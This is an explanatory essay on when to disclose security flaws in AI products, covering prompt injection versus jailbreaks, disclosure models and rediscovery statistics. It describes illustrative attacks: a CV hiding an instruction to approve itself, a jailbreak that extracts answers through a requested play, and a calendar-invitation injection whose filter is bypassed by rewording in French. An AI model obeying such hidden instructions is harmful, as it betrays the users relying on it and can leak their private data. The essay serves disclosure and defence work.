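# How Security Findings About AI Products Build on One Another, and When to Disclose Them

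## Vulnerabilities in AI products and the ways to disclose them

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone break its security, for example by reading another person's data. Chatbots, email assistants and AI coding tools have vulnerabilities like other software, and outsiders find many of them. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), which relays reports between finders and software makers, treats these as open questions. In its guide to disclosure, CERT/CC asks, for instance, whether a finder may admit to knowing of a vulnerability without giving any details.

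Security researchers have argued for decades about how to disclose vulnerabilities. The disagreement is sharper for AI products because a flaw in one product often exists in its competitors too, and a fix often stops only the version of the attack that prompted it.

### Bugs, prompt injections and jailbreaks

People report three different problems as "AI flaws". One is the ordinary software bug. Paganini (2023) reported in *OpenAI* that on 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users began to see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored data. The problem was not in the language model, and programmers could fix it fully by finding and correcting the faulty code.

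In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, and the system obeys it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it.

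A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a developer might configure an AI maths tutor to give pupils hints but not answers. A pupil could get the answers by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads them aloud.

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained (Willison, 2024). By his definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins its developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. In the prompt injection example, the recruiter is the victim of a candidate who never touched the recruiter's computer, whereas the pupil in the jailbreak example is both the user and the attacker. Partly for this reason, vendors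 disagree about whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Many jailbreaks end up on social media, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws.

A vendor can't patch a prompt injection the way OpenAI patched its library bug. David C explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text separately so that the database engine never runs the text. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream and predicts what comes next. Vendors can make the attack harder by training a model to give their own instructions priority or by marking the CV as data, but David C thinks there is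 a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. The weakest remedy is a filter for known phrases, since an attacker can reword the same request endlessly.

Jailbreaks are hard to fix for a similar reason. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, but the model keeps the ability to fulfill them. If the developer trains the tutor to turn down requests for plays, it can still do the sums, and the next pupil can ask for a marked homework sheet instead.

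A sturdier repair limits what the system can do once an attack has succeeded. David C relays the rule that a model processing text from some party should, while doing so, have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open private files, whatever the email contained. Following this rule means giving up features, which is presumably why vendors don't always do it. "Fixed" can therefore mean anything in AI products from blocking one phrase to removing a capability.

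### Where the fix happens

For many AI products, the vendor makes a server-side fix on its own computers, which protects all users at once without an update. Other fixes protect only the users who install them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, defines the patch gap as the time between a fix's release and its installation by users. Silvanovich works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Her colleague Willis (2025) described an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", which occurs when the maker of a component has a fix ready but the companies that use the component in their products haven't yet adopted it.

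An AI product can run partly on the vendor's servers and partly on the user's computer. The model behind a coding assistant usually runs on the servers, while the program that reads and edits files is installed on the programmer's laptop and needs updating like any other program.

Server-side fixes also leave fewer public traces. A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that from 2019 the catalogue's rules allowed an entry for a cloud vulnerability if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. Cloud companies generally did not disclose the rest. Microsoft (2024) then announced that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers had nothing to install. A count of CVEs for AI products therefore probably misses many flaws that vendors fixed on their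 own servers.

### The life of a report

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A finder first has to work out where to send the report, which is surprisingly hard with AI products. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and that only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous. Some vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws under set rules. Some also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow those rules. Without that promise, a finder may hesitate to report a flaw, because a product's terms of service can forbid the probing that revealed it.

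The vendor then triages the report: staff check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. If they accept the report, they develop a fix, and the finder may test it. Testing is worthwhile because a first patch can be incomplete or introduce a new vulnerability, which Project Zero (2019) recalls happening on several occasions. During this time, those who know of the vulnerability usually agree to keep it private, a period called an embargo. The vendor then releases the fix, a CVE may be assigned, and the vendor, the finder or both publish the finding.

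Attackers may use the flaw at any point in this sequence, or never. Time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's publication and its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that adversaries do not care what the finder and vendor have agreed, so an embargo offers no protection against them. An embargo also does not prevent rediscovery, the independent finding of a vulnerability that someone else already knows about. Google and the security firm Codenomicon both found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, at around the same time. CERT/CC recounts that the OpenSSL team suspected a leak when the second report arrived and quickly went public, so less remediation was ready that day than better coordination might have allowed.

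The phases can occur in other orders. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* counts the possible orders of six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is in place on users' systems, the public learns of the flaw, a working exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. Six events can be arranged in 720 ways, but most are impossible because a vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about or deploy a fix that isn't ready. The model also assumes that a public exploit immediately informs the public of the flaw, and that the vendor knows whatever the public knows. These constraints leave 70 orders. In CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, the bad orders include those where attacks begin before the vendor learns of the flaw, and the good ones include those where the fix is in place before any attack or public exploit.

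### Full, coordinated and partial disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing all technical details at once, whether or not a fix exists. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, its defenders believe that it lets customers protect themselves and press the vendor to act, and that it lets other researchers check the finding. But attackers get the details on the same day, possibly well before a patch, so *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes the practice as a blunt way to force a vendor to respond.

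In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed time. Many finders set a disclosure deadline, which is how many days after the private report they will publish. Project Zero's deadline is currently 90 days.

Partial disclosure means publishing some information about a vulnerability, such as its existence, type or fix, while withholding the rest. A finder can combine it with coordinated disclosure by reporting privately, respecting an embargo on the details and still announcing something in the first week. Partial disclosure takes three forms, and the important difference between them is which information is published.

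The smallest disclosure is an announcement that a flaw exists. Since July 2025 Project Zero has published, within about a week of each report, the vendor's name, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. A typical entry in its *Reporting Transparency* records a report to Apple on 30 October 2026 concerning "macOS Frameworks", with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis wanted companies further down the supply chain to know that a fix was coming, and denied that the notices would help attackers. Project Zero reasons that all complex software has vulnerabilities, so news of one more is no use to an attacker.

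CERT/CC gives the opposite advice: "Don't tease." In its experience, a skilled person who knows only that a vulnerability exists in some feature of a product can find it. Both sides are relying on professional judgement, not measurement, and they may disagree less than they seem to, because CERT/CC's warning concerns a *feature*, whereas "macOS Frameworks" covers an enormous amount of code. The smaller the area an announcement leaves to search, the more it helps attackers. Search time matters too. Silvanovich reports that language models have made attackers faster at finding vulnerabilities, so an announcement that was harmless in 2019 may not be now.

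A finder can publish a flaw's type or effect without the details, for instance by saying that a shared document can make a certain assistant reveal private files. Users can then keep shared documents away from the assistant. CERT/CC says the aim is to give users enough information to protect themselves while withholding the exploit code, to slow attackers until a fix is out. It warns that the disclosure fails in its purpose if it has too little detail to make anyone act. But attackers can learn where to look from the same details that let users avoid the danger. With prompt injection, there may be little left to withhold, because the attack is written in ordinary language and someone who knows the entry point and the effect can start trying sentences.

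The third form of disclosure is releasing a fix, though people often don't think of it that way. Anyone who can compare the old code with the new can see what the vendor changed and work back to the flaw. Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security change. Silvanovich now argues that because language models read patches so quickly, "zero patch-to-exploitation time" is a reasonable, if imperfect, model of how attackers behave.

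Open-source projects may even publish the repaired code before releasing a fixed version that users can install. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examines Java packages, identifies 40 cases in which the flaw was entered in the US National Vulnerability Database after the fix was made but before the fixed version was released. A server-side fix reveals less because outsiders never see the code, but they can still repeat the old attack, notice that it fails, and vary it until something works.

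### How one finding leads to another

An extension is a finding that builds on an earlier one, whereas a rediscovery is made without knowledge of the earlier work. The two can be hard to tell apart. CERT/CC cautions that even a casual remark about interesting problems in a product can prompt others to look there, so two similar reports may not be independent.

An invented example shows the four kinds of extension. Suppose a calendar assistant writes its user a summary each morning. A researcher finds that a hidden sentence in a meeting invitation can make the summary list the wrong room. The vendor adds a filter that removes the sentence, and the researcher publishes the finding.

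Someone else *gets around the fix* by rewriting the sentence in French. The summary gives the wrong room again because the vendor blocked the wording and left the cause. Another reader finds that the original invitation works unchanged on a competitor's assistant, so the attack *transfers* to another product. A third notices a separate, minor bug that lets the assistant email its summary to everyone on an invitation without asking. In *combination* with the hidden sentence, this bug lets a stranger obtain the user's private appointments. Finally, somebody *generalises* the finding by showing that any assistant that reads strangers' text alongside private data has the same weakness, whether or not the text comes from an invitation.

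If someone gets around the filter, the first vendor's users are in danger again, but that vendor at least knows the history. If the attack transfers to another company's product, that company may have heard nothing about it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel observe that a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in another, and that researchers who report a flaw may tell only one developer. Recipients don't normally pass reports on, so a coordinated disclosure with one vendor can amount to full disclosure for its competitors.

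The person who tries the French sentence may be an attacker, or a researcher who reports the gap the same afternoon, which leads to a better fix.

### A question that evidence can answer

The dispute over timing is about exposure, the number of days between when an attacker can first use a flaw and when a working fix protects users. If the fix comes first, exposure is zero. Publishing part of a finding can move both dates. Suppose that under silence an attacker would find the flaw unaided on day 70 and the vendor would deliver a fix on day 80, leaving users exposed for ten days. Now suppose an early announcement embarrasses the vendor into a fix by day 50. If the announcement also leads an attacker to the flaw by day 30, exposure doubles to twenty days, but if the attacker needs until day 45, it falls to five. The announcement reduces exposure only if it moves the fix forward by more days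 than it moves the attack forward.

Nobody can observe the same flaw under both policies, and the relevant dates are hard to find. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, assembled open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them, a patch date for only 15.7%, and the date the vendor received the report for none.

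Total exposure is even harder to work out for AI products. If someone gets around the fix, the first vendor's users are exposed again, and an attack that also works on other products adds days of exposure in products the original finder never tested. The decision to release part of a finding before a fix should therefore depend on whether this shortens or lengthens total exposure across every affected product, compared with staying silent until the fix.

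## Theory of when early publication helps and when it harms

Since the early 2000s, economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied whether announcing a flaw early speeds up the fix more than it speeds up the first attack. They reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how fast a vendor works without public pressure and how likely an attacker is to find the flaw independently.

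### Vendors who fix too slowly

The usual argument for a disclosure deadline is that vendors take too long to patch without one. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this argument in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public-interest body such as CERT/CC knows of a flaw and decides how long to give the vendor before publishing. A quick patch costs the vendor more than a slow one, while its customers bear much of the damage from delay. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own, and the chance that they have done so grows every day.

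On these premises, the best policy is to set a deadline somewhat earlier than the vendor would like, rather than to publish immediately or stay silent permanently. Ozment reports in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that this result still held when Arora and colleagues allowed for users who fail to install patches.

The vendor has to believe the threat of publication, so the coordinator must sometimes publish with no patch ready and accept the attacks that follow. Schneier similarly argues in *Debating Full Disclosure* that researchers could start giving vendors a head start through private reports only because full disclosure had been the norm, and that this arrangement works only while the threat remains.

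A deadline is less useful if the vendor has no real fix to speed up. Arora and colleagues note that the protected period affects the quality of a patch as well as its speed. A vendor rushing to stop a prompt injection, for example, may just block a phrase. Ozment describes a related model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, in which the right deadline depends on the difficulty of the patch, the danger of the flaw and the users affected. They found no policy that could guarantee a patch from every vendor when several vendors' products share a flaw.

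It is also unclear whether new products, which include most AI products, should have longer or shorter disclosure deadlines. Arora and colleagues favour longer ones because attackers don't know new products well yet. Ozment suspects shorter ones are better because many people will find the most obvious flaws soon after launch.

All this assumes that attackers would eventually have found the flaw. If they wouldn't have, a slow vendor does little harm, and a disclosure deadline mainly alerts attackers to the flaw. Ozment objects that the model was built without weighing the harm of early publication against the actual risk of rediscovery.

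### Flaws that nobody else would have found

Rescorla's 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, treats rediscovery as the main question. He imagined someone who is the first to find a flaw in a widely used program and can either report it or tell no one, not even the vendor.

Rescorla assumes that if the finder of a flaw reports it, the vendor releases a patch on the same day the public learns of the flaw. Attackers then attack users who haven't installed the patch, causing damage C_pub. If the finder stays silent, there may be no attacks. But an attacker may find the flaw and use it secretly until somebody notices, causing damage C_priv. The vendor then releases a patch, the public learns of the flaw, and users suffer C_pub as well as C_priv.

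Let p be the chance of rediscovery, and assume that every rediscoverer is an attacker, which favours reporting. Silence then has an expected cost of p × (C_priv + C_pub), and reporting costs C_pub for certain. So reporting reduces the damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

This condition is hard to meet. If public exploitation causes 100 units of harm and the quiet period before it causes 25, p has to exceed 80%. Rescorla expected the quiet period to cause fairly little harm, because few attackers would know about the vulnerability and heavy use would reveal it.

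He also expected p to be low. He fitted a curve to the ages of 1,391 vulnerabilities at the time people found them. In this curve, the chance of finding a given flaw within a period Δt is 1 − e^(−Δt/θ), where θ, the average time to discovery, came out at 48.6 months. He thought even this slow rate was probably an overestimate, and he couldn't rule out that the supply of flaws was so large that searching didn't noticeably reduce it. In that case p would be close to zero, and publication would do harm with almost no benefit.

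Rescorla's model counts harm next year for less than harm today, so reporting a flaw may not be worthwhile even if someone will eventually find every flaw. For reporting to be worthwhile, discovery by an attacker would have to do 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher at a discount rate of 3% a year, and 52% more at a rate of 12%. Rescorla thought both differences unlikely.

Rescorla's estimate of p assumes that people find flaws in random order, so any remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that experience had taught him "very much the opposite", because other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. Ozment estimated that nearly 8% of credited Microsoft flaws were rediscovered while the company worked on patches. He lists several reasons why discoveries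 cluster, including that people use similar tools, that the security-critical part of a product may be small, and that news of a new type of flaw prompts people to look for more examples. The last reason matters most for early publication because it means an announcement can raise p.

Rescorla also left out any pressure that publicity puts on vendors, saying that no good data showed such an effect. Arora and colleagues' whole argument depends on that pressure, so much of the disagreement is about how vendors respond to publicity, which neither model can settle.

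Rescorla's weakest premise for AI products is probably that a flaw becomes public when it is fixed. He concedes in a footnote that the calculation changes if a vendor can repair a flaw without revealing it, which he considers generally impossible for open-source software but perhaps possible for closed products. A server-side fix comes close to meeting that condition. If nobody outside learns of the flaw and users have nothing to install, C_pub falls to almost nothing, and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies a report. In that case, Rescorla's argument supports telling only the vendor.

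He limited the argument to new examples of known types of flaw, and accepted that research into new types might well be worthwhile. The argument would not have applied to the first demonstration of prompt injection, but it would apply to a later finding that yet another assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email.

### How much attackers learn

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, started from two slogans that can't both be right in general. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while a wartime poster warned that "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article, which sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

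| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Deciding whether to disclose is easy in the open-source and military cases. It is harder in the information-sharing case, because the same details help both attackers and defenders. Flaws in AI assistants often seem to fall into this category.

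Secrecy protects best against a first attack, and gets weaker as attackers try repeatedly, learn from their attempts and share what they learn. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft of the argument, gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser. But if that trespasser survives and tells friends, everyone walks around it. Swire (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list post defending the comparison with physical security, says that repeated attempts, learning and communication "tilt heavily toward openness" for computers.

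Attackers should have an even greater advantage against a chatbot, since anyone with an account can try one wording after another with little effort or expense. Swire, who uses hidden pits as an example of a defense, says defenders can recover some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones unpredictably between attacks. A vendor does something similar when it changes the filters on its own servers, but only for as long as it keeps changing them.

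According to the wiki, Swire thought the open-source view relied on three assumptions, any of which can fail: that disclosure gives attackers little help, that it improves the design of defences, and that it spreads good defences to other people. The third assumption is easy to overlook. Disclosure is more useful when many third parties need the information and nobody can inform only the friendly ones. If an attack on one email assistant works on six others, a public notice may be the only way to reach vendors the finder has never dealt with, though the notice helps them only if there is a defence to copy.

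Swire and Adam Shostack, a security specialist, debated the first assumption. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) argued that it is harder than Swire allowed to estimate how much attackers learn, and that a low guess leads to bad decisions. Swire had compared the belief that disclosure never helps attackers to the theory that financial market prices already reflect all information, public or private. Shostack replied that attackers need only enough information, not all of it, and that nobody knows how well the underground trade in flaws supplies it. Swire answered that if attackers need so little, they are already closer to fully informed, so there is less reason for secrecy.

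That may be true of flaws that are already circulating underground. For other flaws, Shostack's point makes partial disclosure look riskier, since a fragment may be all an attacker needs. In a reader's response, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) criticised Swire for assuming that disclosure covers every detail, when supporters of disclosure don't recommend publishing everything.

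### Weaknesses without a patch

Arora and colleagues, Rescorla and Ozment all wrote about ordinary software, where a flaw usually has a patch. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked what happens to the argument when there is no patch. They were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and described the staged release as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding the model back was futile, and one of them pointed out that disclosure of software flaws is often delayed by only about a month.

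Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too freely from the debate over disclosing software flaws. They argue that publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because patches are often easy to write, remove the problem completely and reach users quickly, and because attackers are fairly likely to find the flaw anyway. If some of these conditions are missing, the advantage can disappear. They cite a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every affected building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

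They expected misuse of AI to resemble the locks more than the software. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no vendor can fix with an update. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

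They argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. It does little for a top expert who could have discovered the finding anyway, or for someone who can't understand it. The zone is wider when the finding is easy to apply, and a prompt injection written in plain English is very easy to apply.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that helps people misuse AI, so their conclusion doesn't directly apply to flaws in AI products. Some of these flaws are like ordinary software bugs, and others are closer to the master key. When a bug leaks chat titles, the vendor can correct the code, so the software argument holds. Prompt injection resembles the master key because the weakness is part of how the system works, but the vendor can at least update the product for all users at once. It can also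 remove a capability, though this makes the product less useful. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument would fail for any AI flaw that the vendor can fix easily and permanently, and also where attackers already have the knowledge.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe choose to exclude this reason and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible for writing a norm, but if a finder knows that a rival will publish on Friday, delaying until Monday won't protect anyone.

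### A worked illustration

A short calculation can connect these arguments. It is an illustration with invented rates and comes from none of the papers.

Suppose attackers have the same small chance r of finding the flaw each day. The chance that they have found it by day T is then about 1 − e^(−rT).

| Daily chance of discovery | Fix takes 30 days | Fix takes 60 days | Fix takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
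| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 59% |

This is Rescorla's formula with r in place of 1/θ. His θ of 48.6 months gives an r of roughly 0.07% a day, or a 6% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. At that rate, cutting the repair time from 90 days to 30 prevents an attacker's discovery in about one case in 25, compared with one in three at 1% a day. Silvanovich's observation that language models have sped up attackers' searches implies that r is rising, which makes delay more harmful.

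It also makes disclosure less harmful, because silence was providing less protection. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and reaches a compatible result. In that model, disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only when the hacker could easily find an unknown flaw anyway.

**Adding a hint.** Suppose the finder announces on the first day that the flaw exists, and says roughly where. The hint multiplies the attackers' daily rate by k and shortens the repair from T0 days to T1. Attackers now have the flaw before the fix with probability 1 − e^(−krT1), compared with 1 − e^(−rT0) under silence. The hint lowers the risk only if

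k < T0/T1.

If a hint cuts the repair from 90 days to 60, it does more good than harm as long as it makes attackers less than 1.5 times as fast. The finder can judge this without knowing the daily rate of rediscovery, r, because r cancels out. If r is 0.1%, the risk that an attacker rediscovers the flaw before it is repaired is 9% with no hint, 7% with a vague hint that makes attackers 1.2 times as fast (k = 1.2), and 16% with a hint that triples their speed. If the vendor doesn't work any faster, any hint that helps attackers does more harm than good.

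The limit on k is looser if the finder wants to reduce the days of exposure rather than the chance of any exposure. An attacker who finds the flaw on day 50 has forty days to use it if the fix arrives on day 90, but only ten if it arrives on day 60. When r is small, expected exposure grows with the square of the repair time, so the limit on k becomes about (T0/T1)², or 2.25 in this example. A finder who fears a single catastrophic theft should use the stricter limit, since one day of exposure may be enough for the theft.

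CERT/CC's advice against teasing implies that k is large, and Project Zero tries to keep k near 1 by naming only a broad product area. When several vendors share a flaw, k and T0/T1 can apply to different sets of companies. A hint about one assistant may help attackers against all its competitors while pushing only the named vendor to act faster.

**Adding extensions.** Suppose there is a probability q that someone gets around each fix as soon as it appears, and that each new repair takes as long as the first. The expected number of repairs is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), so the expected time without a working fix is T/(1 − q). If half of all fixes fail, a 90-day repair becomes 180 days on average, and one flaw in four needs at least three repairs. At q = 0.8, the average is 450 days.

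Hurrying a vendor can therefore leave users unprotected for longer, even if it gives attackers no help. A careful repair that takes 90 days and fails one time in five leaves users unprotected for about 112 days on average, compared with 120 days for a rushed repair that takes 60 days and fails half the time. The days after a failed first fix are also more dangerous if the finder published the details alongside it, because attackers already know how the original attack worked.

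Treating q as constant is a simplification, because a vendor may learn from each failure. A bypass may also take months to appear, and the fix protects people until then. Publishing full details can help here, since other researchers can test the fix properly and report a gap before an attacker uses it.

The calculation ends when the vendor has a fix, so it leaves out the patch gap, the time before customers install that fix. *Network Security*, an economic model of vendors' disclosure policies, treats this gap as part of the vendor's dilemma, because publishing a flaw along with its update helps attackers against every customer who hasn't installed it.

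Warnings can also help before there is a fix. If half the users switch off the risky feature when they read the hint, half as many people are at risk, so for small risks the finder could tolerate a k of about 3 instead of 1.5. But the hint must be specific enough to act on, and such hints are the most likely to raise k.

Some vendors never fix a flaw without publicity, so for them T0 is infinite. If a vendor would take 400 days to fix a flaw reported privately but 60 once customers complain, a hint can make attackers six times as fast and still lower the risk. The finder rarely knows at the start which kind of vendor has received the report. One way to find out is to report privately and wait 30 days. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw during that wait is 3% or 26%, depending on which rate in the table applies.

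## Statistics from ordinary software on publicity, fixes and attacks

The models don't show how much publicity speeds up a vendor's fix or how soon an attacker would find the same flaw independently. Researchers have estimated both for ordinary software, mostly with data from before 2018. None of them could randomly choose which flaws to publish, so the published flaws in their data may differ from the secret ones in ways that also affect fixes and attacks.

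### How publicity changes patch times

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability reports. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In studies of waiting times, "more likely" usually refers to the chance that a flaw still without a patch gets one on a given day. On that reading, disclosure made the daily chance about 2.4 times as large. A revised version was published in a journal as Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

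Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled took longer to patch. The researchers thought this might reflect CERT/CC's better communication with vendors and the value of its analysis, so a good private coordinator may also speed up fixes.

A saving of 29 days is close to that in the last section's example, where a hint was justified only if it sped attackers up by a factor of less than 1.5. But the 29 days came from publishing the flaw at once, which probably speeds attackers up much more. A vague notice would help them less, but this study doesn't measure how many days such a notice would save.

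The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalyses software data, plotted how long the flaws in the team's 2001–2003 data stayed unpatched. The raw curves don't show the faster patching that people expect for publicly disclosed flaws. These curves and the 29-day estimate could both be right. If finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors patch the worst flaws first, private reports will appear to get fast patches until someone adjusts for severity. The 29-day estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences.

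### Attacks before and after publication

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users, set up to record attacks. Fourteen honeypots collected traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public catalogue and searched the traffic for known signs of attempts to exploit each one. They classed each vulnerability as secret, published without a patch, or patched. A vulnerability counted as secret until someone published it, even if attackers already knew about it.

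They then compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that stayed secret over the same period. By this method, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per host per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw added 0.25, presumably because attackers learned of the flaw from the patch.

These averages appear to rest on a sign error. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the paper's table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated effect of publishing to about 0.25 attacks a day and nearly eliminates that of patching a known flaw.

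The paper's regressions don't make the estimates more reliable. One compares each flaw at different stages and estimates that publication adds 0.11 attacks a day and a later patch adds another 0.17. Another, which accounts for the time since publication and patching, implies that patching a known flaw prevents about 31 attacks per host per day. That is hard to believe when the average for every category of flaw was below one. The estimates are unreliable because the honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few frequently attacked flaws can greatly change any average.

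The paper's figures for the first attack are more useful. On average, it came 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but only 16 days after if a patch came out with the announcement. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches contain information that helps attackers build their tools, which supports treating a patch as partial disclosure. The dates are rough because the honeypots ran for a total of 58 days. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they measure attempted attacks rather than the damage done.

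In a much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) examined how attacks spread from one firm to another. They compared flaws whose finders immediately published everything with flaws whose finders first told the vendor or a security company. They write in a post for LSE Business Review that their data were 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. Bhattacharya, in a course summary of the paper, dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

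After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm that hadn't yet been attacked ran a higher risk on any given day. The total number of attacks stayed about the same because attacks also ended sooner. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly more firms affected and slightly fewer attacks overall.

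Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers gave up earlier because defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier, so they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their inference is reasonable, but the alerts record only what attackers did, and attackers may have given up for other reasons. Damage can also change when the total number of attacks doesn't, because an attack in the first week probably meets more unprotected computers than one two months later.

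Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported many vulnerabilities. The researchers suspect that attackers deliberately choose these periods because defenders are overstretched. If so, publishing the same details in a busy month exposes users to more risk than publishing them in a quiet month.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two teams estimated rediscovery rates in 2017, mainly to inform a debate about whether governments should report the flaws they find or keep them for spying.

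Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in products such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, and counted how often records showed more than one finder. They first put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes and revised the rate to 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome between 2009 and 2017 and 21.9% for Android between 2016 and 2017. They consider the revised rate largely in line with the original result, and it is still above the 1% to 9% found in earlier work.

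Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept to itself. Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. According to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, they found that only about 6% of the flaws were discovered by someone else within a year. Sophos quotes their finding that such exploits and the flaws behind them last 6.9 years on average, although a quarter last less than about 18 months.

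Much of the difference comes from the samples. Many researchers study Chrome and Android, some of them hoping for a reward, and they report the same easy flaws repeatedly. A group that collects exploits has reason to keep the flaws that others are unlikely to find. The two teams also identified rediscoveries differently. The Harvard team counted a second report to Google even if it never became public, whereas the RAND team could recognise a rediscovery only when somebody made the flaw public. Neither method detects a criminal who finds a flaw and secretly uses it.

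The Harvard rate is the better guide for someone who has just found a flaw in a popular product. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. Applying that share to Chrome's 10.8% rediscovery rate gives at least a 6% chance of rediscovery in the first month, or roughly 0.2% a day. Someone else is therefore about as likely to find a given Chrome flaw within a month as to find one of RAND's exploits within a year.

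Rescorla's curve assumes a constant rate of discovery, so it can't reproduce this early cluster. The cluster fits Ozment's point that people tend to find the same flaws, and presumably they often look at the same time. Reporting privately and waiting 30 days to see how the vendor responds is therefore riskier than a constant rate implies, because the wait covers the period when a second discovery is most likely.

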